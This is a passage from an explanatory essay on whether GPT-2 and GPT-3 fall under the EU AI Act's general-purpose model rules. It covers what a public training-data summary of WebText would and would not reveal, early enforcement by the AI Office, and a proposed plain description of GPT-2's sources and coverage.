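GPT-2 therefore falls short of the threshold by a factor of roughly 19 to 26. It would also have missed the threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> in an earlier draft, which the law firm Orrick compares with the final version in *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold because its examples of models below 10<sup>23</sup> came from non-commercial researchers, whom it did not consider typical of the developers the Act should cover.

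An explanatory passage in the Act supports the opposite view, because it says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. GPT-2 has enough parameters, and its 40 gigabytes of training text was a lot in 2019, but the Commission judges what counts as a large amount by current practice. One of its examples is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-2, that took 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train.

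GPT-2 could still qualify as an exception if it did a wide range of tasks competently, but Radford and colleagues' results make that hard to argue, so it is probably not a general-purpose model under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

GPT-3 is above the compute threshold. Training its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Most of its training text either came from pages linked on Reddit or passed a filter trained partly on such pages. The extra compute makes GPT-3 more capable than GPT-2, but doesn't mean that its corpus represents people any better.

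### What a public summary of WebText would show

Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies even to models that anyone can download and reuse freely. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets minimum requirements for every summary.

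For text collected from the web, the summary must name the crawlers (the programs that downloaded the pages), give the collection dates and describe the content. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that companies must also list the top 10% of the domains they used, which the template ranks by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains instead, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal website. The article also says that companies have to describe the languages and demographic groups their data covers.

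If GPT-2 did fall under these rules, OpenAI would have to publish such a summary for WebText. Judging by OpenWebText, the public reconstruction, which has 311,000 domains, the top 10% would be a list of about 31,000 names. They would account for more than three-quarters of the documents, since 1% of the domains supply 75% of them.

| Question about WebText | Would the summary answer it? |
|---|---|
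| Which sites supplied the most text? | Yes |
| Which languages does it cover? | Yes |
| Why did a page qualify? | Possibly, if OpenAI described the 3-karma rule |
| Who voted for the pages? | No |
| Who wrote them? | Only in broad terms |
| Which pages did the threshold exclude? | No |

The list of domains would show how many news sites there were and how few came from, say, Nigeria. But a domain identifies a publisher, not the people who chose its articles. The BBC would probably appear near the top whether the pages came from Reddit's links or from a general crawl of the web. A blogging service would appear as a single name, even if thousands of people had written its blogs.

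Reddit's indirect influence would be even harder to see. DCLM's classifier was trained on answers from r/explainlikeimfive, but a developer can use it to select pages without adding those answers to the corpus. Reddit could then affect which pages a model is trained on without appearing on the list of domains.

Companies must tell businesses that build products on their models how the training data was selected. They don't have to make this information public, and developers of freely reusable models can be exempt from providing it. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the karma rule in its 2019 paper, so in that respect it may have revealed more than the Act would require.

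The EU has begun to enforce these rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the National Law Review, a law that delayed other parts of the AI Act left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

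The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received them, and that the copyright questions went especially to companies that had not published a training summary or joined voluntary talks. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

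Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain those models, and if some information about the training data no longer exists, they can say so and explain why. The training-data summaries for older models may therefore be the least complete, although these models' corpora are among those researchers have studied most.

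### The case for keeping the label

"General-purpose" describes how people can use a model, as it does for a computer. It does not imply that the model represents the population. In this sense, the label is accurate for a model that does many tasks well. On many tasks, such as finding the date of a meeting in an email, the views of the people who wrote the corpus hardly matter.

A corpus's coverage can limit which tasks a model can do and how well it does them. GPT-2 could continue a sentence in English but not in Bangla, and it wrote better about Brexit than about obscure technical subjects. A claim that it can do many tasks is more accurate if it includes the languages and subjects.

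Another defence, that a model can express many views if the user asks for them, is partly true. Adding one favourable adjective to the prompt made GPT-2's stories about South Sudan positive on average. But when Jiang and colleagues asked the original GPT-2 to write as a Democrat or a Republican, its answers identified which party favoured a person or group only slightly better than always guessing "Democrats". Later assistants can follow such instructions more fluently, yet Anthropic's model exaggerated Russians' disapproval of sex between unmarried adults when asked to answer as a Russian. Prompting also helps only users who know that the default answer leaves something out.

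The best defence of OpenAI is that no corpus could represent everyone, so it would be unfair to criticise the company for failing to build one. Gururangan and colleagues accept that nobody can collect a random sample of everything people have written. Even such a sample would give prolific writers more weight than people who write little, and a sample that weighted each person equally would be a different corpus.

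Pollsters can't interview everyone, but they name the population they want to describe, report whom they reached and estimate how far off their results might be. Developers could likewise say, at least roughly, whose language a corpus is meant to represent and whose it contains. They could also test a model on different groups' language to learn more about how far off the corpus might be. No corpus can be a perfect sample, so developers shouldn't promise one, but some corpora are still more representative than others, and developers should still say what theirs contain.

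### A more accurate description of GPT-2

A short description of GPT-2 could state its tasks, its sources and the people they cover without using the word "general-purpose":

GPT-2 is a 2019 research model that continues English text. With a suitable prompt it can also answer questions about a passage, translate, summarise and recall facts, but often badly. OpenAI trained it on about 8 million public web pages that Reddit users had linked to by December 2017, in posts with at least 3 karma. OpenAI removed Wikipedia and most pages in other languages, and avoided some subreddits with offensive content. Much of the text came from news sites and blogs. Nobody has measured who wrote the pages or who voted for the posts, but in 2016 about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men and about two-thirds were under 30. The corpus leaves out people whose words never reached a public web page, and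 is not a representative sample of English speakers or of any country's population.
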